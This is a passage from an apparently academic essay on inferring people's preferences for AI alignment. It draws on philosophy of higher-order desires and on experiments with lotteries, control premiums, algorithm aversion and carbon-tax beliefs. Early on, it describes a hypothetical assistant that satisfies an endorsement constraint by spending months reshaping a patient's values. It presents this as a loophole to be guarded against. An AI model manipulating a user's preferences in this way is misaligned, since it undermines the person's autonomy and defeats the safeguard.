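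Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn endorsement into a limit on what a system may do. They write τ for the whole course of an interaction, including the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, and the system's actions, up to a final time T. Her preferences at that time are θ_T. The limit is

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D_refl is her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. D_refl is high if she would have preferred some change to the course of events that was readily available. The system tries to improve her well-being as far as it can within this limit and several others. Kanwal and Tran call these limits "meta-preferences", though it is the designers who set them and not the person.

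How to measure D_refl is an open problem. It requires deciding how to elicit or infer her dissatisfaction, which parts of the history to treat as revisable, and how to combine her immediate wants, goals and values if they still disagree at time T. A patient whose end and means conflict may have that kind of disagreement, so someone would have to work out how to resolve it before applying the formula to her.

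Judging by her final preferences also creates a loophole. Suppose the patient initially values human care at four points, so she rates the doctor at 84% and the machine at 86%. If the assistant sends her to the doctor, she is two points worse off by her own standards. The assistant then spends months telling her how much human contact matters, until she values it at ten points. Looking back, she rates the doctor at 90% and does not regret the choice, so the assistant has met the limit by changing her preferences.

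Kanwal and Tran address this with a separate limit on how far her preferences may drift from where they would have been under a comparison policy. If she would have stayed at four points under that policy, a three-point cap on drift would rule out the assistant's campaign, but also an honest conversation that led her to ten points for good reasons. What the cap rules out depends heavily on the comparison policy, which Kanwal and Tran say could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others.

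### Why a higher-order preference should have authority

If settling a conflict between preferences requires a preference about those preferences, then settling a conflict at that second level seems to require a preference at a third. A patient who grew up in a family that despised neediness might want a human doctor, wish she didn't, and wish she could stop being ashamed of wanting one. Her second-order preference supports the machine, but her third-order preference supports the doctor, and a fourth-order preference might reverse the answer again.

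In later work, which Ferreira reviews, Frankfurt says that a person can end the regress by making up her mind. She is *wholehearted* if she has decided without reservation and sees no need to consult any higher preference. Someone who has wholeheartedly decided to be faithful to his wife doesn't have to ask whether he values valuing fidelity. Frankfurt afterwards proposed a weaker condition, that the person is satisfied with her higher-order desire and has no interest in changing it. This seems right for the faithful husband, but the ashamed patient, who is the one needing advice, is neither wholehearted nor satisfied.

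Gary Watson raised a more basic objection in 1975. He asked why a second-order desire should have authority over other desires when it is itself only a desire. David Lewis answers that to value something is to desire to desire it. His thoughtful addict desires the high but doesn't value it. Frankfurt admits, however, that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and it is hard to see a careless wish as a person's considered values. Michael Bratman argues that the authority comes from a decision instead. On his account, the smoker identifies with her wish to abstain if she decides to treat it as a reason in her planning and is satisfied with that decision. A developer who accepted this account would need evidence of such a decision, and one answer to a survey question doesn't provide it.

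Watson also suggested that some attitudes that look second-order are really first-order. The smoker may want to lose her craving only because she wants healthy lungs. We could check by asking whether she would still want to lose it if cigarettes were harmless. The patient might be happy to keep her preference for a human doctor if doctors were as accurate as machines. In that case, her wish to lose that preference mostly reflects her concern for accuracy, and it doesn't show that accuracy should outweigh human care while she still wants both. Someone who wishes she didn't like champagne, because it is expensive, can still be right to buy a bottle now and then while she likes it.

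The economist Robert Sugden objects that relying on second-order preferences gives authority to a supposed higher moral self rather than to the person who makes the everyday decisions. Ferreira replies that second-order preferences needn't be moral, since a smoker may want to quit just to save money. He also distinguishes helping someone act on a second-order preference from forcing her to. In his example, Elizabeth smokes and says she would like to quit, and a government can offer her free appointments with a specialist without banning cigarettes.

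Social approval may still strongly influence what people say about their own desires. A smoker may say "I wish I didn't want to smoke" because she thinks she ought to wish it. A patient may disown her wish for a human doctor because she is talking to an assistant that plainly favors evidence. Ferreira suggests discarding survey answers that come too quickly to be thoughtful, but this does not filter out conformist answers.

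Precommitment may be better evidence. If the smoker hands her cigarettes to a friend, she is giving something up to resist her own desire. But Bernheim and Rangel would treat this as one more choice, with no more authority than her choice to buy a cigarette the next day. She may also have wanted to impress the friend.

People can also come to endorse whatever they can get. Jon Elster describes someone who misses a promotion and decides that the top job was never worth having. A patient whose clinic has replaced its doctors with machines might learn to approve of machines in the same way.

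Finally, a person's second-order preference may depend on who asks about it. In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong describes a person who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred but who will want, each year, to live until the next. Suppose she has no settled view about which of these preferences she would rather act on, and will adopt the view of the first philosopher she meets, who could be a defender of long-term plans or of the wishes of the moment. Even if either philosopher would argue honestly and she would wholeheartedly endorse her conclusion, whoever arranged the meeting has decided the outcome. An AI assistant that asks a patient to reflect has similar power, because it chooses when to ask, how to word the question and which examples to give.

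The assistant could tell her that her answer depends on how it asks, and let her think again. It could also try several prompts and act only on the preferences that survive all of them. This applies the logic of P* to her preferences about her preferences, and it has the same drawback, because adding prompts leaves fewer preferences to act on. Sugden thinks that preferences of any order are useless as a standard if they shift with trivial changes of context. Ferreira agrees about preferences that are wholly unstable, but thinks that many others change for predictable and sensible reasons. Experiments that confront people with their own inconsistencies give some idea of how many preferences change in this way.

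## The view that the means are part of what people want

The patient who values being examined by a person gives up some accuracy by choosing the doctor but gets something else she wants, and most choices involve a tradeoff like this. On the view that people care about the means themselves, many apparent conflicts between ends and means are also tradeoffs of this kind. They look like conflicts only because the observer has left out part of what the person wants.

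### Outcomes that include how they came about

Amartya Sen gave the idea its standard form by distinguishing a *culmination outcome*, the final result alone, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes the process that led to it. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) argues that people's preferences may depend on that process, "including the identity of the chooser". In one of its examples, a guest at a garden party sees the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't rush to take it himself. The culmination outcome would be the same either way, since he would end up in the same chair. The comprehensive outcomes would differ, because only by rushing to the chair would he have grabbed the best seat for himself.

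The distinction can also explain choices that look inconsistent. Another of Sen's guests declines an apple when it is the last one in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. If we consider only what he ends up with, he prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. His choices are consistent if we consider comprehensive outcomes, because these include whether he took the last apple, which he doesn't like doing.

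For the patient, a correct diagnosis from a doctor and a correct diagnosis from a machine are different comprehensive outcomes. Her utility then has two parts:

utility = accuracy + h × (1 if a person treats her, 0 if not)

As before, h is the accuracy she would give up to see a human. If she knows the machine is right 90% of the time, she should choose the doctor only if h is above 0.10, or ten percentage points.

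Over a hundred diagnoses, the machine makes ten mistakes and the doctor makes twenty, so a patient who chooses the doctor accepts twice as many errors in exchange for human care. Whether this makes sense for her depends on how much an error would harm her. Suppose she values human care at 4 units whatever the illness. If a wrong diagnosis of a rash would do 20 units of harm, human care is worth 4/20, or twenty percentage points of accuracy, to her. The doctor is only ten points less accurate than the machine, so she should see the doctor. If a missed cancer would do 200 units of harm, human care is worth only two points, and she should use the machine. A patient who values human care equally in every case would therefore not always choose the doctor.

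### What people pay to keep control

Economists have tried to measure how much people will give up to use a particular means. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) studied the wish to rely on oneself. Participants previewed quiz questions, some for themselves and some for a partner, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. They then made ten choices between winning $20 if they answered one of their own questions correctly and winning $20 if their partner answered one of his correctly. For each choice, the screen showed their estimates for both questions.

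Someone who cared only about money would pick the question with the higher estimate. Overconfidence can't explain a different choice, because a participant's estimate already reflects any overconfidence she has. According to the published version, *The Control Premium* (2014), participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of their choices, while their estimates justified doing so in only 56.4%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to bet on herself.

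In the working paper, that range corresponds to three to six percentage points of the chance of winning, well short of the patient's ten. But the bets that participants chose won only about 40% of the time, so a few points were a sizeable share of their chance of winning. The patient gives up ten points out of ninety, or 11%, which falls inside the range. Neither comparison is clearly the right one. Participants also differed widely. By the stricter of two ways of calculating the premium, most gave up nothing for control, but 18 of the 69 gave up an average of 15 points.

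Uncertainty about the partner could produce the same pattern, just as distrust of a machine can look like a preference for doctors. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants the partner's own estimate, his score on an earlier quiz and the difficulty of his question. The average premium per person did not fall. But when this group's choices were pooled, the excess of bets on oneself nearly disappeared, largely because a few people repeatedly paid to avoid relying on themselves. The test weakens the uncertainty explanation but does not rule it out.

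Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value the right to make a decision that also affects someone else. One participant could choose a project and the effort to put into it, or delegate both decisions to a partner. She stated the lowest effort from the partner at which she would delegate. At that level, she found keeping the right and giving it up equally attractive, and each option was a gamble with known odds. The researchers later showed her the same two gambles as plain lotteries and asked how much money each was worth to her. If she valued the lottery from delegating at 70 and the one from keeping control at 60, she had demanded 10 in compensation for losing the right to decide. Most participants demanded some compensation. An online atlas of replications, in its entry *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, lists one replication of the study, by Buffat and colleagues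 (2023), as successful.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, first found two lotteries that a participant liked equally, then asked what she would pay to pick between them herself instead of having another person pick for her. Because she liked both equally, picking had no practical benefit. Among 1,422 people online, 53.8% would pay to choose and 27.1% would pay not to. The first group offered 14% of the lottery's expected value on average and the second offered 9%, so the average across everyone was only 5.0% in favour of choosing. That average fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, which fits Sen's point that people care who does the choosing.

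None of these experiments measures h directly. The participants were paying to rely on themselves or to decide for themselves, whereas the patient leaves the diagnosis to someone or something else either way. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, a study by Ferreira and colleagues in France and Japan, tested three possible motives for keeping control and detected only self-reliance, with no significant effect of independence from others or power over them. This makes the experiments an even weaker guide to h, because a wish for self-reliance gives the patient little reason to prefer a doctor to a machine.

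*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) came closer to her situation by comparing human experts with algorithms. Its *conjoint* design described two options by the same few features and varied each feature separately. In the first of three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. The expert and the algorithm each offered a return of 3% or 21%, and each either left the final decision to the participant or invested automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

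Raising the algorithm's return moved the average rating 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while giving participants the final say over its decisions moved the rating only 0.5 points. In the second experiment, people had a real £1 to invest, and having the final say made no detectable difference. In the third, which was about dating, the expert or the algorithm picked a partner with 75% or 95% accuracy, and having the final say mattered more (1.7 points) than the extra accuracy (1.3 points).

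If every point on the rating scale meant the same, the investors would value a final say over the algorithm about as much as four percentage points of return, and the daters would value it about as much as 26 points of accuracy. These figures are rough because a rating doesn't show what someone would actually give up. Participants showed no clear overall preference for the human expert in investing and a slight one in dating. Schaap and colleagues did not test medicine, and the difference between their two settings is a reason not to apply either number to it.

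A developer could estimate h for patients from choices that vary accuracy and human care separately. Suppose the best-fitting score is

score = 20 × accuracy + 2 × (1 if a person treats her, 0 if not)

Human care then adds as much to the score as ten points of accuracy, so h = 2/20 = 0.10. To rule out distrust, the developer would have to copy the first step of Owens and colleagues' study and ask each patient how often she thinks the doctor and the machine would be right in her case.

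### What would count against it

A term for the means can explain any choice if the observer sets its size after seeing the choice. When the patient turns down a machine ten points better than the doctor, the observer can say that h is above ten. When she turns down one nineteen points better, he can say that h is above nineteen. If she then accepts a machine only five points better, he can say that she cared less about human contact that day. This is close to the explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann found hard to exclude, that a person wants to do exactly what she does.

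The philosopher John Broome suggested that an observer should treat two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. Like Bernheim and Rangel's test for frames, this rule would count human care as a difference, but not a place at the top of a list. It stops the observer from inventing a term for every choice, but the observer must decide what is reasonable, which people disagree about.

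Prediction is a harder test to manipulate. Suppose a patient prefers a doctor who is right 80% of the time to a machine that is right 84% of the time, but prefers a machine that is right 92% of the time to the same doctor. Then h, the value she places on human care, is between four and twelve points. If she next has to choose between a doctor at 70% and a machine at 85%, she should take the machine. If she chooses the doctor, a fixed value for human care can't explain all three choices, and the observer has to look for another explanation, such as that she doesn't believe the stated figures.

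Owens and colleagues ran a version of this test. They checked whether each participant had a fixed price for control, so that she bet on herself whenever the cost was below that price and never when it was above. The choices of 69 out of 84 people fitted this pattern, but that number overstates the support for it, because 45 of them had never gone against their own estimates, which fits a price of zero. Of the 39 people who had gone against their estimates, 24 made choices that fitted some fixed price. So most of these 39 acted as if they were weighing a cost, but a substantial minority did not.

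The premium also seemed to depend on what participants saw. Another group saw the two questions but never had to estimate their chances. They bet on themselves about five percentage points more often than the main groups, which implies an average premium of about seven points. The researchers think that seeing the estimates on the screen had made the main groups reluctant to pay for control. The patient's h might shrink in the same way if she sees the accuracy figures, in which case it is unclear which value a system should learn.

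A further question is whether someone who cares about the means in one situation also cares about them in others. In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) first asked participants to choose between giving €15 to a children's cancer charity and giving €2 to another participant, and 93% chose the charity. The donation then depended on doing something objectionable. In one game, participants had to lie to another person to secure the donation, and 39% refused. In another, they had to declare anonymously that they supported the destruction of the environment, and 44% refused, although the statement had no other effect.

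Across six such games with 548 people, between 20% and 44% chose the principle over the better result. Confusion doesn't explain this, because when the researchers rearranged the games so that the honest or decent act also produced the better result, 88% to 96% of a separate group chose it. In five of the six games the participants' own pay was not at stake, so their refusals to give up the principle for a better result are good evidence that many people care about the means themselves.

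But most of the people who refused in one game did not refuse in the next. No two games had a correlation above 0.2. Given the refusal rates, if each person's six choices had been unrelated, about 9% of participants would never have put principle first and about 28% would have done so exactly once. The actual figures were about 10% and 27%. Generosity was much more consistent, since how much someone gave away in one simple task predicted how they behaved in the other tasks that set their own interests against someone else's.

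The economist David Hugh-Jones and the psychologist Valerio Capraro reviewed the study for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. Both thought it did not show that such preferences are unstable in general. Capraro pointed out that a person can be firm about one moral rule and indifferent to another. Someone may never lie yet see nothing wrong with a bribe that helps a charity. David Reinstein, who summarised the reviews, added that the laboratory lie seemed to him more like a bluff in poker than a serious deception.

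Their objection gives no reason to doubt that the patient has a steady preference for human doctors. It does count against dividing people into those who care about means and those who care only about results, a shortcut that a developer might otherwise take. If a system inferred from her refusal to lie, or from her wish to choose her own dates, that she generally values process, that inference would give it little basis for recommending a human doctor. It would need evidence of her preferences about doctors in particular, preferably from several choices at different levels of accuracy.

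### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

Robert Sugden's position doesn't depend on such evidence. He gives up preference satisfaction as the standard because of his criticism of the inner rational agent. In "The Opportunity Criterion" (2004) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that it is good for people to be able to get whatever they may want and are willing to pay for, whether or not their wants are coherent. One set of options gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set and something more, regardless of what she would choose from either.

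Joe takes cake or fruit depending on how they are displayed, but Sugden doesn't have to find out which one Joe really prefers. The cafeteria serves him well if it offers both at prices he can afford. Sugden also doesn't think that inconsistency makes opportunity less valuable. He describes a *responsible* person, who treats whatever she does, now or later, as her own doing, even if it doesn't fit a plan. On this account, the patient who books an unpleasant test and then cancels has used two opportunities, and no one has to decide which choice was the mistake.

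A clinic that offers the machine, the doctor, and the machine with a doctor's veto is therefore better for her than one that has dropped the doctor, even if she would never have chosen him. But the criterion can't rank a clinic that has only doctors against one that has only machines, since neither set of options contains the other. Like P*, it leaves many decisions unsettled, including what a clinic should drop when it can't afford all three.

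Some people also want fewer options, like the owner of the smart pantry with her small bags of Doritos. Sugden thinks that behavioural economists exaggerate how often people want to be restrained, and he doesn't object to restraints that people choose and pay for themselves. The 27.1% in Freundt and colleagues' experiment who would pay not to choose are a different case, but a defender of the criterion can say that they value an extra option, handing the decision over. This reply works for a patient who is happy to tell the clinic to decide for her, but not for one who would blame herself just as much for handing the decision over, as in Bernheim's example of the man who splits a prize out of guilt.

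The criterion is also hard to turn into a training target, because a reward model scores individual options, while Sugden compares sets of options. An assistant can respect the criterion by keeping all three arrangements available and describing them accurately, but it still has to mention one first. If the patient tends to take whichever comes first, the assistant's ordering will usually determine what she gets. Developers who then train on her choice will treat it as a reason to keep that ordering, and the criterion gives them no basis for objecting as long as the other two arrangements stay on the list.

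## Do people change the choice or the principle when shown the conflict?

Three of the four views predict how a person will respond when she sees that her choice breaks a principle she has endorsed. If the choice was a mistake, she should change it and keep the principle. If she cares about something the principle leaves out, such as how a result comes about, she should keep the choice and drop or qualify the principle. If her second-order preferences have authority, she should be able to say which of the two she stands behind. The fourth view, that choices should decide, makes no prediction and counts whatever she does next as another choice.

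Economists have tested this mostly with lotteries, where the principles are exact rules and researchers can pay people according to what they choose.

### A rule, a choice and a chance to reconcile them

For *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first stage, participants read a series of rules and decided whether to let each one choose for them or to choose for themselves. Any one of a participant's answers could determine her payment. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so nobody could judge a rule by particular prizes.

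Six of the rules were standard principles of rational choice. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, the rule selects A over C for you. Another six were the same rules reversed, so reversed transitivity would select C over A. The last six were meaningless fillers. Anyone who accepted rules just to please the experimenter or save effort would accept the reversed ones too.

In the second stage, participants made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. In the third stage, each participant saw every rule she had accepted beside the choices that broke it. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and the wording favoured none of these options.

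The lotteries below show how this works for transitivity. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) adapts them from a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden. One random draw determines the payoffs of all three lotteries, so each column shows what they would pay on the same draw.

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
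| A | €24 | €5 | €5 | €12.60 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 | €10.70 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 | €9.00 |

Suppose a participant accepts transitivity in the first stage. In the second, she chooses C over B, B over A, and A over C. Given her first two choices, transitivity requires choosing C over A. In the 1991 experiment, which used half these amounts in pounds, 21% of 100 participants made these three choices.

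In the third stage she sees the conflict. She can repair it by reversing any one of the three choices, but each repair gives a different ranking:

- If she now picks C over A, her ranking is C, B, A.
- If she now picks B over C, her ranking is B, A, C.
- If she now picks A over B, her ranking is A, C, B.

By keeping the rule, she accepts that at least one of her choices was wrong. The rule doesn't determine which one, so any of the three lotteries could end up as her favourite.

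She might also have a reason to drop the rule. Perhaps she chose B over A to avoid getting €5 on a draw that would have paid €14, C over B to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9, and A over C to avoid getting €9 when she could have had €24. If avoiding regret matters to her, she may want to keep all three choices.

### What the participants did

On average, about 85% of participants accepted each standard rule and about 10% accepted each reversed one. But accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for participants who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

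In 468 cases, a participant's lottery choices broke a standard rule she had accepted. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. For transitivity, which had only 41 violations, they changed their choices in 66% of cases, dropped the rule in 5%, and left the conflict unresolved in 17%.

Some people seem to obey any rule they have accepted. When participants broke a reversed rule, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. In the fairest comparison, people who had accepted both versions of a rule changed their choices in 40% of violations of the standard rule and 19% of violations of the reversed one. So perhaps half of the changes in this group had little to do with the rule's merits.

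The conflicts that people left unresolved are hard to interpret because some participants probably got tired. In a version of the experiment where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

Others may not have seen the problem. The most popular rule, which 90% accepted, was *dominance*. It says to take a lottery if its chance of paying more than any given amount is never lower than the other lottery's, and is sometimes higher. One pair that tested it was:

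| Lottery | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $16 | 85% chance of $19 |
| Second | 5% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $3 | 90% chance of $19 |

The second lottery dominates, but the first looks better to someone who compares the prizes one by one and notices $16 against $3. It is hard to think of a taste that would justify choosing the first. Yet participants left 49% of dominance violations unresolved and dropped the rule in another 21%. If people often fail to correct even this kind of error, leaving a choice unchanged is weak evidence that someone meant it.

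### Which rules people treat as binding

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. The original totals gave extra weight to people who broke many rules and to rules with many questions; dominance alone accounted for 194 of the 468 violations. For each rule, Bayle and colleagues calculated the share of violations that each person repaired by changing their choices, and they compared the standard rules with their reversed versions.

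For all six rules, people preferred the standard version, and accepting it did not predict following it. But people repaired violations of the standard version more often than violations of the reversed one for only two rules, transitivity and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under the second rule, if you choose an option from a larger set, you should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. A patient breaks it if she picks the machine with a doctor's veto from all three arrangements, then switches to the machine alone when the clinic stops offering the doctor alone.

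This result gives developers some reason to treat circular choices as noise when they come from one person, but not when the circle appears only in the pooled choices of many people.

The negative results for the other four rules are less firm. Under one of these, *consistency*, someone who chooses one lottery over another should do so again when offered the same choice. Participants repaired a high share of their violations, 79%, by changing their choices, but they broke the reversed version of the rule only seven times, which is too few for a useful comparison.

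Bayle and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 451 Americans that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Of the participants, 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its reverse, so more than a quarter must have accepted both, although they contradict each other. On average, people who broke the standard rule repaired 21% of their violations by changing a choice, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. People seem to take the standard rule seriously, but most violations of it did not lead to a corrected choice.

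Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains the pattern. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives involve comparing whole lotteries. Three of the other rules, as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them, involve mixtures of lotteries. One is *independence*, under which someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. People may break such rules more often because the rules are hard to apply, and may then fail to see the violation when someone points it out.

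This explanation fits five of the six rules. The exception is consistency, which is arguably the simplest rule but showed no clear effect. Bayle and colleagues also point out that one lottery was clearly better in two of the three tests of transitivity, so a violation was probably a slip and easy to recognise. The particular lotteries may therefore matter as much as the rules.

A rival explanation for violations of independence is that people understand the rule and reject it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found early support for this in 1974. They asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices that tested a version of the rule, then gave them arguments for and against it, and few changed their choices. In a second experiment, participants read both arguments before choosing. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that these participants found the argument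 against the rule more convincing, although in one of the two problems most of them chose as the rule requires. Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test with larger samples and real payments, and the violations again persisted.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment with 500 people gives independence little support either. Participants changed their choices in 31% of violations of the standard rule and in the same share of violations of its reverse. Those who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking dropped the standard rule about as often as they changed their choices (30% and 27%). Those who scored below average changed their choices more often (36%) than they dropped the rule (17%). The more reflective participants therefore sided with the rule less often, whereas we might expect them to do so more often if breaking independence were simply a mistake.

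Bayle and colleagues mention both rejection and complexity, but these explanations conflict because someone who doesn't understand a rule has not really rejected it.

### A different design and the opposite result

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the standard rules look too attractive. A standard rule is likely to seem sensible beside its reverse, and nothing on the screen gave a reason to break it. In their experiment in Bonn, Herweg and colleagues left out the reversed rules and called each rule a "choice assistant". They showed 237 participants how the outcomes of one lottery corresponded to those of another, which made it easier to see what they might regret. Participants then reviewed all their choices under a rule together, whether or not they had broken it.

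Fewer people accepted the rules. Acceptance ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for *branch independence*, which says that a payoff two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. As in the earlier experiments, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant in the end accepted the rule and followed it, and as intentional if she in the end rejected the rule and still broke it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

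That result includes people who never accepted the rule and so had no conflict to settle. Among people who had accepted it, the intentional share falls from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to what people do when they break a principle they endorse.

An earlier version of the paper provides a better comparison. In it, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to another 112 participants, who saw the lotteries in the same plain format Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. None of them broke dominance, so the figures cover three rules.

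| Violations of a rule the person had accepted | Number | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Herweg and colleagues, three rules | 95 | 11% | 36% | 52% |
| Herweg and colleagues, transitivity | 42 | 0% | 31% | 64% |

The two experiments' results for transitivity differ sharply, even though both explained the rule with the same picture. The experiments did use different lotteries, wording and revision screens, and we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

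It is also unclear whether regret explains the intentional violations. The plain format didn't show how the outcomes lined up, which should have made regret a weaker reason to break a rule. Yet 83% of the clear violations of transitivity were intentional with the plain format, compared with 73% with the formats that made regret easier to see. These figures include violations by people who had never accepted transitivity.

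### Reconsidering choices without naming a rule

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without asking them to accept any rules. They described the same choice in several ways. For example, students might see an investment once as a two-step gamble and once as a single gamble with the odds already worked out. If a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or the choices should be the same.

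The question itself could have pushed students to change their answers, so the researchers also asked about pairs of choices that already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later made 46% of their inconsistent pairs consistent, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular choices from 38.1% to 5.3%.

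This is probably the best evidence that many such choices are mistakes, though the choices were hypothetical. In 46% of their explanations for revising, students said they had made a mistake at first. In another 38%, they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principle involved, but the second explanation suggests that reconsidering partly created a new preference.

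The students' choices also became much more consistent, but only slightly more stable from one session to the next. Their first answers in the two sessions matched 68% of the time, and their final answers matched 72%. Most students saw different sums of money in the second session, but even among those who saw the same sums, the match rate rose by only about five percentage points.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline, with a rate of about 14% at both the start and the end. Some students chose differently at a later stage of the investment if they had earlier turned down a safe option, even though they now faced the same options. People who care about what they gave up earlier might choose this way deliberately. Benjamin and colleagues tested one theory based on this idea and found that it did not explain the pattern.

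### From lotteries to ends in life

A rule about lotteries is only a partial substitute for an end such as an accurate diagnosis. Rules like transitivity govern how a person's choices should fit together, but not what she should want. A patient who wants accuracy but chooses a doctor over a more accurate machine can still follow all of these rules if she distrusts the machine or values human care.

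The lottery experiments also leave out distrust almost entirely, because participants know the odds. And participants lose little by dropping a rule about coloured circles, whereas few patients would decide that they don't want an accurate diagnosis. Patients are more likely to qualify the end by saying that they want accuracy but also want a person to examine them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants didn't have that option, because they could only keep a rule or drop it.

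In experiments by Nielsen and Rehbeck, Bayle and colleagues, and Herweg and colleagues, accepting a principle didn't predict following it. This is the finding most likely to apply outside the laboratory. For example, a patient can sincerely say she wants accuracy and still choose much like someone who never said so.

Those who treat poor choices as mistakes can point to the students who revised their inconsistent choices and kept the rest. But the three lotteries show that we may know a person has made a mistake without knowing what she prefers. Defenders of choice can reply that revisions, like other choices, depend on how the experimenter asks. Under Bernheim's test, they can still disregard a first choice if the person misunderstood it, as many of those who violated dominance probably did.

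Between a third and a half of the conflicts remained after people had seen them, so asking a person whether she endorses the choice or the principle will often not resolve the conflict. This is a problem for the view that second-order preferences should decide. In some cases people kept the choice that violated the rule and rejected the rule. This fits the view that people value the means, but nobody has yet shown that this was their reason.

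An experiment with people who rate AI answers could separate these explanations better. Researchers could first ask raters of medical answers whether they want a rule to choose for them, such as "pick the answer that specialists judged more accurate". They would also offer the reverse of that rule and a rival rule, such as "pick the answer that a doctor wrote". The raters would then compare pairs of answers, seeing each answer's source and the specialists' verdict, and estimate how likely each answer is to be accurate.

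In the last stage, raters would see the choices that broke their rule, mixed with choices that followed it. They could change a choice, drop the rule, limit it to certain cases or leave everything alone. A random half of the raters would also see evidence of how often the specialists had been right.

If a rater chose an answer that she herself considered less accurate, and she switches when shown the conflict, she probably made an error. If raters switch mainly after seeing the specialists' record, they more likely had distrusted the specialists. A rater who accepts the evidence but keeps her choice may value something else about the answer, or may not care much about accuracy. Researchers could test which is true by offering her two answers from the same doctor that differ only in accuracy.

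The researchers should also vary the wording and repeat the test weeks later to see whether the revised choices last. If raters repaired violations at the rates in Bayle and colleagues' sample, 21% for the real rule and 7% for the reversed one, the experiment would need roughly 90 people who broke each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the explanations with one another would take many more people.

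## Is the conflict a matter of trust? Carbon taxes and decisions by machines

Unlike the participants in the lottery experiments, people in everyday life usually have to judge the odds themselves. A *trust-conditioned choice* is one that would change if the person trusted the means, or whoever runs it, more or less. If most conflicts between ends and means come from such choices, they should disappear once we take people's beliefs into account, because people would be choosing sensibly given what they expect the means to do.

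Carbon taxes and diagnostic machines are useful test cases because researchers have studied what people believe about them as well as what they choose.

### A tax that most households would gain from

In late 2018 the French government froze its carbon tax at €44.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It had planned to raise the tax to €86.20 by 2022, but gave up after mass protests by the "Yellow Vests", a movement that began over fuel prices. In February and March 2019, Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, asked 3,002 French people about a different design. The tax would rise by €50 per tonne, adding 11 cents to a litre of petrol, and the government would use the revenue to pay every adult an equal €110 a year.

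10% of respondents approved of the carbon tax, 70% disapproved, and the rest had no opinion. Their beliefs about the tax were far more pessimistic than estimates from household budget data.

| Belief about the tax | Share who held it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| My household would gain | 14% | 70% of households would gain |
| The poorest households would gain | 19% | They would gain more than richer ones, on average |
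| It would reduce pollution and fight climate change | 17% | It would cut French emissions by about 0.8% |

After adjusting for household size, the average respondent expected to lose €89 a year, whereas the average household would gain €24. Respondents guessed fairly accurately how far fuel consumption would fall, so their mistake did not come from assuming that people would go on using as much as before. Even if nobody cut back at all, 77% of respondents would still have underestimated their gain.

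The third belief is harder to call a mistake. A 0.8% cut in French emissions would reduce the world's emissions by about 0.01%, so someone who takes "fight climate change" to mean making a noticeable difference can reasonably answer that the tax would not do so. Almost half of those who called the tax ineffective expected people to cut their fuel use by more than economists expect.

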